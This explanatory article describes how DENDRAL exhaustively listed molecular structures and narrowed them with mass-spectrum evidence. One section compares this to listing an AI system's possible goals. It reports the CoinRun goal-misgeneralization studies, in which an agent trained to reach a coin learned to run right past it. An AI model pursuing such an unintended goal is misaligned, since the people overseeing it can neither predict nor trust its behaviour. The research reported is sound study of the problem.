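# Exhaustive hypothesis generation in DENDRAL, and whether an AI system's possible goals could be listed the same way

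## What problem was DENDRAL built to solve?

DENDRAL was a research project at Stanford University, begun in 1965, whose computer programs worked out the structure of unknown organic molecules from laboratory data. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, who include founders of the project, call it the first application of artificial intelligence to a problem of scientific reasoning in their retrospective, *DENDRAL* (1993). The name is short for "dendritic algorithm", the procedure at the core of the programs. This procedure lists every structure that a given set of atoms could form, each exactly once. The rest of the system used chemical evidence to cut that list down.

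### Molecules, formulas and isomers

A molecule is a group of atoms held together by chemical bonds. Each kind of atom normally forms a fixed number of bonds, called its valence. Hydrogen forms one, oxygen two, nitrogen three and carbon four. A molecular formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they connect. The formula C2H6O, for instance, means two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen.

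Two different molecules have that formula. In ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, the two carbons are bonded to each other and the oxygen is attached to one of them. In methyl ether, the oxygen sits between the carbons. Chemists call such molecules isomers. According to the entry *isomer* in IUPAC's standard dictionary of chemical terms, isomers differ in physical or chemical properties because they differ in structure. A chemist who knows only the formula therefore does not know how the substance will behave. DENDRAL's task was to find the arrangement of the atoms, which is called structure elucidation.

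Chemists usually draw a structure as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The graph shows which atoms are connected but omits angles and distances, so a molecule and its mirror image have the same graph. The early DENDRAL programs treated such pairs as a single structure because the instrument they relied on produced nearly the same data for both.

A chemist can write out both candidates for C2H6O by hand, but larger formulas soon have too many. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, by Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, gives the example of amines, a family of compounds built around a nitrogen atom. The formula C3H9N has four isomers. The nitrogen can sit at the end of a three-carbon chain, on the middle carbon, between a one-carbon and a two-carbon piece, or at the center of three single carbons. C20H43N has 14,715,813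 isomers.

Anyone can check these figures without DENDRAL. An amine of this kind is a tree with nitrogen at the root and at most three branches leading outward from each atom, with hydrogens filling the remaining bonds. Mathematicians have long counted such trees, and OEIS's *Number of rooted ternary trees with n nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives the same two numbers at 4 and 21 nodes (the nitrogen plus 3 or 20 carbons). Between those sizes, the count rises from 17 isomers with five carbons to 1,238 with ten.

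Suppose a chemist proposes a structure for C20H43N and finds that it agrees with all the measurements. There are nearly fifteen million candidates, and the chemist still doesn't know whether a dozen others, or ten thousand, fit just as well.

### What a mass spectrometer records

The measurements came mainly from a mass spectrometer. The instrument bombards a sample with electrons, which break many of its molecules into pieces and leave many of the pieces electrically charged. An electric field accelerates the charged pieces, and a magnetic field then bends their paths. Lighter pieces bend more sharply, which sorts the pieces by mass (strictly, by the ratio of mass to charge). The resulting mass spectrum lists the masses and the relative amount of each.

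If a molecule gets through unbroken, a chemist can measure its total mass and try to work out the formula from it. Even this step can be ambiguous. On an instrument that reads masses to the nearest whole number, a mass of 14 might be one nitrogen atom, or one carbon with two hydrogens. (Fourteen hydrogens would also add up, but valence rules them out.) A more precise instrument can distinguish the two, since nitrogen weighs 14.0031 units and the carbon with two hydrogens weighs 14.0157.

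Isomers contain the same atoms, so a chemist cannot tell them apart by total mass and has to look at their fragments. *The mass spectrum of ethanol*, a teaching page on docbrown.info, shows only a weak peak at 46, the mass of the whole molecule, and a prominent one at 31. The peak at 31 comes from the fragment left when the bond between the two carbons breaks and a piece of mass 15 comes away. Another peak, at 29, appears when the molecule loses its oxygen and one hydrogen. Ethanol's isomer methyl ether has no bond between carbons, and its fragments come in different proportions.

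Working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum is harder than this example suggests. The molecules in a sample do not all break in the same place, some fragments break again, and single bonds generally break more easily than double ones. The spectrum is a statistical record of all these events. According to Lindsay and colleagues, the chemist has to guess a structure that would have broken into the observed fragments.

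### How the project began

DENDRAL grew out of plans to look for life on Mars. In 1960 NASA asked Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, to set up an instrumentation laboratory there, and the group soon settled on mass spectrometry for chemical analysis. One attraction, as Lederberg recalled in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* (1987), was that the method does not require knowing beforehand which molecules to expect. But the usual computer methods looked up a spectrum in a library of known ones, which would not help with a compound that nobody on Earth had catalogued.

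Lederberg spent 1963 and 1964 finding a way to represent molecules as graphs. His December 1964 report to NASA, *DENDRAL-64*, states the objective as "an exhaustive, nonredundant list of all the structural isomers of a given formula". He had a notation and an outline of the listing procedure but, by his own account, did not know how to turn them into a working program or whether any available computer could run it.

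Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted to model empirical induction, the step from data to a hypothesis that explains them. He needed a concrete task to try this on, at a time when AI researchers worked mostly on puzzles and games. He had met Lederberg in April 1963 at a meeting on computer models of thought. When Feigenbaum moved to Stanford in January 1965, he asked Lederberg for a suitable problem, and Lederberg suggested mass spectra. In a 1984 message that Lederberg reprints, Feigenbaum remembered thinking at once of chess programs. In a chess program, one routine lists every legal move before another part judges which moves are good. Lederberg's algorithm could list every possible molecule in the same way.

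William White programmed a first prototype of the generator that year. Georgia Sutherland then wrote a fuller version in the programming language LISP, and it was running by early 1967. Lederberg demonstrated it to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry in Stanford's chemistry department, who could see that the program ran but contained little chemical knowledge. Djerassi assigned members of his laboratory to the project, in particular Alan Duffield, who worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan, who had joined in 1966, to put the chemists' knowledge into the program.

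DENDRAL never went to Mars. Lindsay and colleagues explain that engineers had frozen the Viking mission's design by 1970, before any computer fit for spaceflight was powerful enough to run DENDRAL. Researchers instead used the programs to study the chemistry of terrestrial compounds.

### What a complete list is

DENDRAL's candidates came from a generator, a procedure that produces the members of a set of hypotheses one after another. The generator was useful because it was complete, meaning that it omitted no member of the set, and non-redundant, meaning that it produced no member twice, even under different descriptions.

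Three-letter strings are a simple case of exhaustive generation. A procedure can start at AAA, run the last letter through the alphabet, advance the middle letter by one, and continue like an odometer until ZZZ. It produces all 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 strings without repeats, and anyone can see why from the procedure itself, without checking the list.

If the letters in a string were atoms in a chain, which has no natural front end, ABC and CBA would describe the same object. A list of all 17,576 three-letter strings would still be complete, but it would be redundant, because the strings describe only 9,126 different objects. One remedy is to keep a string only if it comes no later in alphabetical order than its reversal. Molecules have a much worse version of this problem, because a branching graph can be written in a great many ways, and a good part of Lederberg's work went into choosing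 one standard description for each molecule.

Lindsay and colleagues say the generator had to produce every candidate without repeats because one that left candidates out would not convince anyone, and one that repeated itself would waste time or never finish. Completeness matters more for science. If a chemist rejects every structure on a complete list except one, the remaining one must be the answer, provided that the answer was on the list and the reasons for each rejection were sound.

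Completeness is always relative to a hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses that a fixed language can express under fixed rules. Lederberg, in *Systematics of Organic Molecules, Graph Topology and Hamilton Circuits*, described DENDRAL's main purpose in these terms, as a language in which a program could frame chemical hypotheses. The first DENDRAL generator covered only molecules without rings of atoms, so if an unknown compound contained a ring, the generator would have listed every candidate in its space without including the correct one.

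The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had written in 1961 that for any problem worthy of the name, searching through all possibilities would be too inefficient to be practical. Lederberg agreed about chess, which has roughly 10^120 lines of play, but thought Minsky was too pessimistic about much of science. He argued that computers could search spaces of a million to a trillion candidates, and that many of these spaces were worth searching. The number of twenty-carbon amines is near the lower end of that range.

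Testing all fifteen million structures would be wasteful if the data could exclude most of them first, so DENDRAL worked in three stages, which its builders called plan, generate and test. First, a program examined the spectrum for constraints, such as groups of atoms that the molecule must or must not contain. A second program then listed every structure that met the constraints. A third predicted the spectrum that each of these structures would give and compared it with the real spectrum.

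### The same question about goals

Someone observing a trained AI system is in a position similar to the chemist's. They have a record of what the system did, and many different goals might explain it.

A goal hypothesis is a statement of what a system's behavior aims at, specific enough to predict what the system will do in new situations. To treat goals mathematically, researchers commonly replace them with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers choose a reward function, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each state, until the policy earns a high reward. The developers know which reward function they chose, but they may not know which goal best describes the resulting policy.

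Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent that started each level on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gave a reward of 10. Nothing else gave a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

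At least three possible goals fit the agent's training data: getting the coin, reaching the wall, and moving right. They predict the same behavior on the training levels, much as ethanol and methyl ether have the same mass. Tests with the coin moved gave evidence against the first goal. To separate the other two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going each time, so of the three goals, only moving right still fit its behavior.

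This particular failure now looks fairly easy to avoid. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, kept the training levels unchanged and had their agent form two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chose between them. The agent went on to collect the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for an ordinary agent and 55.50% for a crude baseline that always headed right.

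In each case, though, people or an algorithm came up with a few plausible goals, and nothing guaranteed that the right one was among them. Langosco and colleagues note that other objectives might also explain what their agents did, and that one plausible alternative to the intended goal was enough for their purposes. One alternative was enough to show that training can go wrong in this way, but it would not be enough for someone who needed to predict what a system would do next, because the system might have a goal that nobody had thought of.

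*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that tests of a system's behavior and tests of its internals both assume that goals are enumerable and that researchers can specify them well enough to probe for them. Lederberg could make the corresponding assumption about molecules because chemists already agreed that a candidate was a graph that obeys the rules of valence. It is much less settled whether anyone can define the possible goals of an AI system as precisely and then list them all.

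## How can a program list every molecule exactly once?

The rules of valence determine which graphs count as molecules, but not the order in which to list them. A molecule has no first atom, so a program that built ethanol starting once from the oxygen and once from each carbon would list it three times.

In 1964, Lederberg solved the problem for molecules without rings by finding a starting point in each molecule that doesn't depend on how the molecule is drawn. An efficient procedure for molecules with rings followed in the early 1970s, and it uses the ring-free procedure as one of its steps. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes both.

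### The centroid of a tree

The generator ignores hydrogens until the end, when they fill the remaining bonds. Without its hydrogens, a molecule with no rings is a tree, meaning a graph in which exactly one path connects any two atoms.

In 1869 the mathematician Camille Jordan proved that every tree has exactly one centroid, a kind of balance point. The centroid is usually the atom whose branches each contain less than half of the tree's atoms. Some trees with an even number of atoms have no such atom, and their centroid is the bond that splits the atoms into two equal groups.

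A tree cannot have two central atoms. If atoms P and Q both met the condition, the branch leading from P toward Q and the branch leading from Q toward P would each contain less than half of the atoms. Two branches that small could not cover the tree, yet every atom lies in at least one of them. Similar reasoning rules out two central bonds, or a central bond alongside a central atom.

For C2H6O, the centroid is enough to produce the whole list. Leaving out the hydrogens, the molecule has three atoms, which cannot be split into equal halves, so the centroid must be an atom. Each of its branches can hold only one atom. If the centroid is a carbon, its branches are the other carbon and the oxygen, which gives ethanol. If the centroid is the oxygen, its branches are the two carbons, which gives methyl ether. These are different molecules because their centroids are different elements.

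### From a name to a list

Lederberg first used the centroid to name molecules. The DENDRAL notation writes a molecule as a line of symbols that begins at the centroid. It writes each atom, then a dot for each single bond leading onward and a colon for each double bond, then whatever is at the end of each bond, written in the same way. Propane, a chain of three carbons, becomes `C..CC`, a carbon with two onward bonds, each leading to a carbon.

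Even with a fixed starting point, a molecule could have several names, because its branches could be listed in any order. Lederberg therefore added conventions, called the canons of order, that put smaller branches before larger ones and use further rules to rank branches of equal size. Every ring-free molecule then has exactly one name, its canonical form, so two chemists who draw the same molecule differently will write the same string of symbols.

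The naming scheme can be used to list molecules with little extra work. Whoever writes a name must specify what the centroid is, how many branches it has, how many atoms each branch contains, and how those atoms are arranged. For a known molecule, the structure determines these choices. A program can list all molecules with a given formula by making every permitted choice in turn, in the order set by the canons. Each molecule has one name and the program writes each name once, so it lists each molecule once. Lindsay and colleagues note that the same method could run through all ring-free molecules of every formula in dictionary order, although it would never finish.

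C6H14 is small enough to work by hand. It has six carbons, and the canons take central bonds before central atoms.

If the centroid is a bond, three carbons lie on each side of it. Each of these branches already has a starting point, the carbon attached to the central bond, so it needs no centroid of its own. The other two carbons either continue the chain, making the branch straight, or both attach to the first carbon, making it forked. The central bond can therefore join two straight branches (hexane), a straight one and a forked one (2-methylpentane), or two forked ones (2,3-dimethylbutane). Swapping the straight and forked branches gives the same molecule, and the canons permit only one order, so the program never builds the duplicate.

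If the centroid is an atom, five carbons remain, and each branch must contain fewer than three. Two branches can hold at most four carbons, which is too few. Three branches can hold 2 + 2 + 1, and four branches can hold 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. Branches of one or two carbons have only one possible form, so each division gives one structure. The first is 3-methylpentane, or `C...CC.CC.C`, and the second is 2,2-dimethylbutane, or `C....CCCC.C`.

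That makes five isomers in all. For larger formulas, the program repeats the same method more times, dividing each branch into smaller branches. A five-carbon branch already has eight forms.

Valence is the only chemical rule this procedure applies, so some of the graphs it produces are chemically unstable. For C8H16O, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum's *Heuristic DENDRAL* reports 790 ring-free graphs that obey valence, of which 698 are chemically stable.

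### Why rings needed a different method

A ring usually has no balance point. In a ring of six carbons, all the atoms are in equivalent positions, so none stands out as the place to begin.

In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference*, Sheikh, Buchs and colleagues (1970) extended DENDRAL to molecules with rings for the first time. A later paper in the same series, by Masinter, Sridharan and colleagues (1973), explains how this worked and why the project replaced the method. The program took the ring-free structures it had already generated, picked two hydrogens, and connected the atoms that carried them with a new bond.

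But the same ring structure can come from several different trees. For example, methylcyclopentane is a ring of five carbons with a sixth attached. It can be made by joining the right pair of atoms in hexane, 2-methylpentane or 3-methylpentane, because cutting the ring at different bonds leaves different trees. The program therefore had to compare each new structure with those it had already made, and Masinter and colleagues found that this took an inordinate amount of computer time. They wanted a method that would never build duplicates.

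The method they adopted temporarily treats each ring or connected system of rings as a single large atom, called a ring superatom. Every atom inside a superatom belongs to at least one ring, and cutting any one bond does not split it. A superatom also has free valences, which are bonds available for attaching other parts of the molecule. With each ring system treated as one atom, the molecule is a tree again, and the centroid works as before. The program must now also list the superatoms.

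The program treats a double bond as a ring of two atoms and a triple bond as two such rings. This looks odd chemically, but it lets one procedure handle both rings and multiple bonds.

### Listing the rings of C10H19N

Lindsay and colleagues illustrate the method with C10H19N. Ten carbons and a nitrogen with no rings or multiple bonds would have 23 hydrogens, and each ring or double bond removes two. This formula has four fewer than 23, so every structure must contain two rings, two double bonds, one of each, or a triple bond. Chemists call the number of missing hydrogen pairs, here 2, the degree of unsaturation.

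The program first divides the atoms into groups that will form ring superatoms and a remainder that will not be in any ring. Each ring group needs at least two atoms and at least one unit of unsaturation, and the remainder cannot have any unsaturation. Hydrogens always go into the remainder because an atom that forms only one bond cannot be part of a ring. These rules allow 71 ways to divide C10H19N. In 19 of them, a single group contains both units of unsaturation, and in the other 52, two groups have one unit each.

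The book follows the division that puts nine carbons and the nitrogen into one ring group and leaves one carbon over. The next step is to find how many free valences this group has:

F = S − 2K + 2 − 2U

Here F is the number of free valences, S is the sum of the valences of the atoms in the group, K is the number of atoms, and U is the group's degree of unsaturation. The formula comes from counting bonds. Connecting K atoms into a tree takes K − 1 bonds, and each ring requires one more, so the group has K − 1 + U internal bonds. Each bond uses one valence from each of the two atoms it joins, and F is the number left over. For nine carbons and one nitrogen with U = 2, S is 9 × 4 + 3 = 39, so F = 39 − 20 + 2 − 4 = 17.

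These 17 free valences have to go somewhere. An atom in a ring spends at least two valences on its neighbors in the ring, so a carbon can have at most two free and the nitrogen at most one. That would allow 19, which is two more than the group has. The program can account for the missing two in three ways:

- One carbon has no free valences. All four of its bonds are inside the ring system.
- Two carbons have one free valence each instead of two.
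- The nitrogen has none, and one carbon has one instead of two.

To find what kinds of ring system these allow, the program removes every atom that has only two bonds inside the group and merges those two bonds into one. The result, called the vertex graph, shows how the rings connect but not how large they are. If one carbon has all four bonds inside the group, the vertex graph is a single point with two loops, which represents two rings that share only that atom. In the other two cases, two atoms each have three bonds inside the group, and the vertex graph is two points joined by three lines.

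The program looked up vertex graphs in a catalog rather than deriving them from scratch. By 1980 the catalog had several thousand entries, including every graph with exactly three lines at each point, up to 18 points, and some with four lines at a point. The program handled atoms with more ring bonds by breaking them into combinations of simpler points.

It then rebuilds the rings by putting atoms back on the lines. Take the case in which two carbons have one free valence each. They are the two junction points, and eight atoms must go on the three lines between them. If the lines were distinguishable, there would be 45 ways to do this. But turning the graph can exchange any line with any other, so only the sizes matter, and there are ten possibilities:

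| Lines with atoms on them | Ways to place the eight atoms |
|---|---|
| One | 8+0+0 |
| Two | 7+1+0, 6+2+0, 5+3+0, 4+4+0 |
| Three | 6+1+1, 5+2+1, 4+3+1, 4+2+2, 3+3+2 |

The arrangement 4+4+0 has two six-membered rings that share a bond. In 3+3+2 every line contains atoms, so the junction atoms have no direct bond. In 8+0+0 two of the lines are empty, so two bonds join the junction atoms, forming a ten-membered ring with a double bond.

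The program next assigns the free valences. Seven of the eight replaced atoms have two each, and the eighth has one. In the 4+4+0 frame, four of the eight positions are next to a junction and four are farther away. The positions within each group are equivalent by symmetry, so there are two distinct places for the atom with one free valence.

Finally, the program assigns the elements. An atom with two ring bonds and one free valence has a total valence of three, so it must be the nitrogen. The program has no choice here, but it would if the group contained two elements of the same valence, such as carbon and silicon. The same frame gives one more superatom when the nitrogen is at a junction. The frame of two six-membered rings therefore produces three superatoms, with the nitrogen at a junction, next to one, or farther away.

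### Putting the molecule back together

The program still has to attach the leftover carbon. Joining it to the superatom gives a tree of only two points. The program then expands the superatom into its individual atoms, and it now matters which of them the carbon is attached to.

In two of the three superatoms, the nitrogen is not at a junction. The two-ring frame then has no symmetry, and each of its ten atoms has a free valence, so the carbon can attach in ten distinct places. In the third superatom, the nitrogen is at a junction and has no free valence, and the frame keeps a mirror symmetry that exchanges the two rings. The carbon can attach to the other junction or to one of the remaining eight carbons, which form four equivalent pairs, so there are five distinct places. Together the superatoms give 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 structures, all from one ring frame in one of the 71 divisions.

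With more pieces, the tree procedure has more arrangements to list. Masinter and colleagues give an example from C6H8 with four pieces: a triple-bonded pair of carbons, a double-bonded pair and two single carbons. Each piece counts as one point. Nine structures have a bond as the centroid, with two pieces on each side, and three more have one of the pieces as the centroid.

Superatoms complicate the procedure because their free valences are not all alike. Suppose the double-bonded pair is at the centroid, with the triple-bonded pair and the two single carbons attached to it. The triple-bonded pair can share an end of the double bond with one single carbon, or both single carbons can be at the other end, and these are different molecules. An ordinary carbon atom at the centroid has no ends to distinguish, so the program only needs a list of what is attached to it.

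### Symmetry and duplicates

Listing every molecule is easier than avoiding duplicates. A program that tries every permitted option at every step will omit nothing. To avoid duplicates, it must also recognize when two different options lead to the same structure. It could in principle check for duplicates afterward, but it would have to generate them all first.

Benzene, for example, has a ring of six carbons with one hydrogen on each, and there are 15 ways to replace two of the hydrogens with chlorine. Placements that match after the ring is rotated by a multiple of 60 degrees are the same molecule, so the 15 placements give only three distinct molecules. The chlorines are on neighboring carbons in six placements, separated by one carbon in another six, and opposite each other in three. Because these groups differ in size, dividing 15 by the number of rotations does not give the number of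 distinct molecules.

Brown, Masinter and Hjelmeland (1972), in *Constructive Graph Labeling Using Double Cosets*, state the problem in general form. A graph has n nodes, and n labels, some of which may be identical, are to be placed on them. If the nodes and labels are numbered, each way of matching them is a permutation, and there are n! of these. Exchanging identical labels, such as two nitrogens, changes the permutation but not the labeled graph, and so does moving the graph onto itself by one of its symmetries. The exchanges form a group A, and the symmetries form a group B. Two permutations γ₁ and γ₂ describe the same labeled graph exactly when γ₁ = αγ₂β for some α in A and β in B.

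All the permutations equivalent to a given γ form a set called a double coset, written AγB. The double cosets divide the n! permutations into non-overlapping classes, and the program has to produce one member of each class.

The paper's first example places three nitrogens and seven carbons on a ten-node graph with four symmetries: leaving it alone, two reflections and a half turn. There are 120 ways to choose the nodes for the nitrogens. The number of distinct placements is the average number that each symmetry leaves unchanged. Leaving the graph alone preserves all 120. One reflection fixes two nodes and exchanges the other eight in pairs. It preserves a placement only if one nitrogen is on a fixed node and the other two occupy an exchanged pair, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 placements. The other reflection and the half turn exchange all ten nodes in pairs, so neither can preserve a placement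 with an odd number of nitrogens. There are therefore (120 + 8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 32 distinct placements.

Mathematicians had known how to do this kind of counting for decades, mainly through the work of George Pólya. But a chemist cannot tell from the count alone what any of the 32 structures looks like. To construct them, Brown and colleagues put the labelings in a dictionary-like order and chose representatives by their place in that order. Comparing every labeling with every other would have taken far too long even with ten nodes, so they broke the task into smaller ones.

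One of their shortcuts is to place one type of label at a time. They demonstrate it on a six-node graph, again with four symmetries, that takes one label *a*, two labels *b* and three labels *c*. There are 60 possible placements. The algorithm first chooses three nodes for the *a* and the two *b*s, leaving the rest for the *c*s. Only eight of the 20 possible choices are distinct. For each of the eight, the algorithm finds which symmetries preserve the choice and considers only those when it places the *a*. Four of the eight choices allow two distinct placements and the other four allow three, for a total of 20 labeled graphs.

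DENDRAL used the same routine to place atoms on the lines of a vertex graph, free valences on the atoms, and elements on the atoms, since all three are labeling problems of this form. Every step can destroy some of the symmetry, as the nitrogen did in the two-ring frame, so the program has to track accurately which symmetries remain. If it misses one, it will list some molecules twice, and if it assumes one that is no longer there, it will wrongly discard a molecule and leave the list incomplete.

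### What was proved

The project therefore needed a proof that the shortcuts don't miss any molecules. The 1972 report proves that both of its main ways of breaking up the labeling problem give exactly one member of each class. The work appeared in a mathematics journal as Brown, Hjelmeland and Masinter (1974), *Constructive graph labeling using double cosets*.

In a companion paper, *An algorithm for the construction of the graphs of organic molecules* (1974), Brown and Masinter prove that their algorithm constructs all the different connected graphs that have a given number of bonds at each node and arise from a catalog of basic graphs. This guarantee depends on the catalog, because if a vertex graph were missing from it, the output would lack every molecule with that arrangement of rings, and no later step would reveal the gap. Brown and Masinter say the catalog contains "most" of the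 basic graphs for the more common organic molecules. Masinter and colleagues checked it where they could, by constructing the graphs in other ways and by comparing it with lists that the chemist Alexandru Balaban had compiled.

The proofs also assume that two structures are the same whenever their graphs are the same. Two rings interlocked like links in a chain count as two separate molecules, because no bond connects them. A chemist who defined sameness differently would need a different list.

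### Confidence in the program

A program can contain errors even if its algorithm is correct. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1980 that nobody knew how to prove that a program correctly carries out an algorithm this complex. They did not seriously doubt that theirs did, but they based their confidence on testing.

The strongest test was to count isomers without constructing them. *Enumeration of the Graphs of Molecules* (1973), a draft from the same period, approaches this with Burnside's lemma, the averaging rule that gave 32 above. A counting program of this kind shares little with the generator, so the two are unlikely to contain the same errors. Masinter and colleagues found that the two totals agreed in every case they could run. Surprisingly, counting the structures was slower than building them, and the team could not go beyond formulas with five atoms other than hydrogen.

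Masinter and colleagues also compared the program's output with Balaban's published lists of isomers. The hydrocarbon lists matched. For one formula containing oxygen, Balaban listed 59 structures and the program listed 62. The three extra structures were legitimate, and Balaban's method should have produced them. Part of that method was manual, and they took the omission as a sign of how easily manual steps go wrong.

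Their test of chemists points the same way. They asked several chemists who did not know the algorithm to write out all the isomers of certain formulas. C6H8 has 159, and none of three chemists, one with a doctorate and two graduate students, got the list right:

| | Structures listed | Duplicates | Omissions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist 1 | 161 | 4 | 4 | 2 with seven carbons |
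| Chemist 2 | 168 | 16 | 7 | none |
| Chemist 3 | 160 | 2 | 1 | none |

The third chemist's list contained three mistakes, but they partly canceled out, so the total was off by only one. A matching total is therefore weaker evidence than a matching list. Some of the omissions were careless, and others involved ring systems that the chemists found unfamiliar or implausible. No one in these trials found a legal structure that the program had missed, or a structure that it had listed twice.

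Masinter and colleagues also used Pólya's formulas to verify the program's individual labeling steps. As a second check, they changed the order of some operations, for instance by including the hydrogens from the start instead of adding them at the end, and got the same isomers each time.

People verified the program's lists by hand for all of the following six-carbon formulas. The first is the one worked out above.

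| Formula | Degree of unsaturation | Isomers |
|---|---|---|
| C6H14 | 0 | 5 |
| C6H12 | 1 | 25 |
| C6H10 | 2 | 77 |
| C6H8 | 3 | 159 |
| C6H6 | 4 | 217 |

Adding one oxygen to the last formula gives C6H6O, the formula of phenol, for which the program listed 2,237 isomers. Nobody had checked that list by hand. Masinter and colleagues saw no clear reason for the program to fail on larger formulas when it worked on small ones, but they left final verification to better counting methods or to a different algorithm that could produce the same lists independently.

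## How did the evidence narrow the list?

The generator lists 698 chemically stable structures without rings for the formula C8H16O. One of them is 4-octanone, a chain of eight carbons with an oxygen on the fourth. In July 1968, Buchanan and colleagues gave their program this formula and the mass spectrum of 4-octanone. With the spectrum, the generator produced only two structures, and a final test rejected the incorrect one, leaving 4-octanone.

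Most of the reduction came from planning, the search for constraints in the spectrum.

### From peaks to substructures

4-Octanone is a ketone, a compound in which one carbon has a double bond to an oxygen and single bonds to two other carbons. That carbon and oxygen form a carbonyl group, which has a mass of 28.

A ketone tends to break at one of the two bonds next to its carbonyl group, leaving a charged fragment that includes the carbonyl group. This fragment may then lose the group as carbon monoxide, which has a mass of 28. In 4-octanone, the carbonyl group sits between a three-carbon chain of mass 43 and a four-carbon chain of mass 57. The first break therefore leaves a charged fragment of mass 43 + 28 = 71 or 57 + 28 = 85, and losing carbon monoxide reduces these masses to 43 and 57.

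The planning rule for ketones works backward from these peaks. If the whole molecule has mass M, the program infers a ketone when it finds two peaks, at masses x₁ and x₂, that meet three conditions:

- x₁ + x₂ = M + 28.
- The peaks at x₁ − 28 and x₂ − 28 are both high.
- At least one of the peaks at x₁ and x₂ is high.

A peak counts as high if it reaches 11% of the tallest one. The two masses add up to 28 more than M because both fragments contain the carbonyl group. For 4-octanone, M is 128, and the peaks at 71 and 85 add up to 156. Their heights are 91% and 60% of the tallest peak. The peaks at 43 and 57 have heights of 100% and 92%.

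These masses also place the carbonyl group between a three-carbon branch and a four-carbon branch. The first has two possible forms and the second has four, so only 2 × 4 = 8 ketones fit.

A more specific rule cut the eight to two. It requires high peaks at 43, 71 and 86 and a peak of any height at 58. The peaks at 86 and 58 come from a rearrangement in which a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen while part of a chain breaks off. From these four peaks, the program infers that the three-carbon branch is straight and that the other branch doesn't fork at its first carbon. Without the peak at 58, the other three would have indicated a forked three-carbon branch.

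### Required and forbidden groups

The program sorted groups of atoms into two lists. Every candidate had to include all the groups on GOODLIST and none of those on BADLIST. For each group it could test for, the program checked whether the molecular formula had the necessary atoms. It then checked whether the spectrum met the group's conditions, and put the group on GOODLIST if it met them all or on BADLIST if it failed any. For 4-octanone, one kind of ketone went on GOODLIST, and ten other groups went on BADLIST, including alcohols, ethers and the other kinds of ketone.

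BADLIST also had permanent entries for patterns that chemists considered too unstable to exist, such as an OH group on a double-bonded carbon. These entries had already reduced the list for C8H16O from 790 graphs to 698.

The generator treated each group on GOODLIST as a superatom, as it later did with ring systems. In the 4-octanone run, the superatom contained seven carbons and the oxygen. The remaining carbon could attach in two distinct places, giving either 4-octanone or 2-methyl-4-heptanone, in which the four-carbon branch forks at its second carbon.

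### Where the rules came from

No textbook contained these rules in a usable form. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) compares the theory of mass spectrometry at the time to the theory of good chess, a collection of general principles with ad hoc rules for the exceptions. The paper includes a condensed dialogue in which a chemist explains to a programmer how ketones break. The programmer writes the rules, the chemist compares the program's output with real spectra, and they look for the cause of each discrepancy. In one case, the program carried out a rearrangement twice when the chemist expected it once, because the programmer had misunderstood the process.

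The project later automated part of this work. For amines, a program worked out every possible arrangement of carbons around the nitrogen. The nitrogen bonds to one, two or three carbons, and each of those carbons bonds to between one and four atoms other than hydrogen. That gives 34 combinations, or 31 without a few trivial ones. For each arrangement, the program predicted the fragments produced by breaking bonds one position away from the nitrogen, and turned the predicted masses into a planning rule.

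In their 1980 book, Lindsay and colleagues report how these rules performed on one of the 14,715,813 amines with the formula C20H43N. The mass spectrum reduced the list to 1,284,792 structures. The program then used data from nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory technique, to count the methyl groups (carbons with three hydrogens). Every fork in a carbon chain adds a methyl group at the end of the new branch, so a low count implies a straight chain. With both kinds of data, only one structure remained.

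Many planning rules use the mass of the whole molecule, but about one spectrum in five has no peak for it. The program MOLION estimated the missing mass by assuming that at least one piece that breaks off the whole molecule also breaks off a smaller fragment. It used the differences between peaks as the masses of pieces that can break off, and added them to the heavier peaks to get candidates for the molecule's mass. For one test compound, the heaviest peak was at 189, and MOLION's first choice was the correct mass, 244. In a trial on 265 compounds, the correct mass was among its top five choices 97% of the time.

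A later planner combined evidence from several breaks. Its user supplied the skeleton shared by a family of molecules and the bonds in it that usually break. Lindsay and colleagues illustrate this with estradiol, a hormone with two oxygens on a skeleton of 18 numbered carbons. One break leaves a fragment containing carbons 1 to 10, and the spectrum should show that this fragment has one oxygen. Other breaks leave larger fragments that also contain carbon 11, carbons 14 to 16, or carbons 11 to 14 and 18. Each of these should still have only one oxygen, so none of the added carbons can hold the second one, which must be on carbon 17. The breaks do not show which of the first ten carbons holds the other oxygen, but natural estrogens usually have one on carbon 3, and a chemist could add that to GOODLIST.

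### Why exclude structures early?

DENDRAL's generator checked BADLIST each time it added an atom, so it could abandon a partial structure that contained a forbidden group, along with every molecule that would have grown from it. Suppose such a structure still needs six more carbons. If they are attached as a single branch, they can be arranged in 17 ways. A program that tested only finished molecules would build all 17 and then reject them.

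The generator could also reject a way of dividing up the atoms before it built either part. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of dividing six carbons and six oxygens into an all-carbon branch and an all-oxygen branch. There are 17 possible carbon branches, but BADLIST rules out every oxygen branch, so building the carbon branches would be wasted work. They found that constraints of this kind reduced the program's running time by several orders of magnitude.

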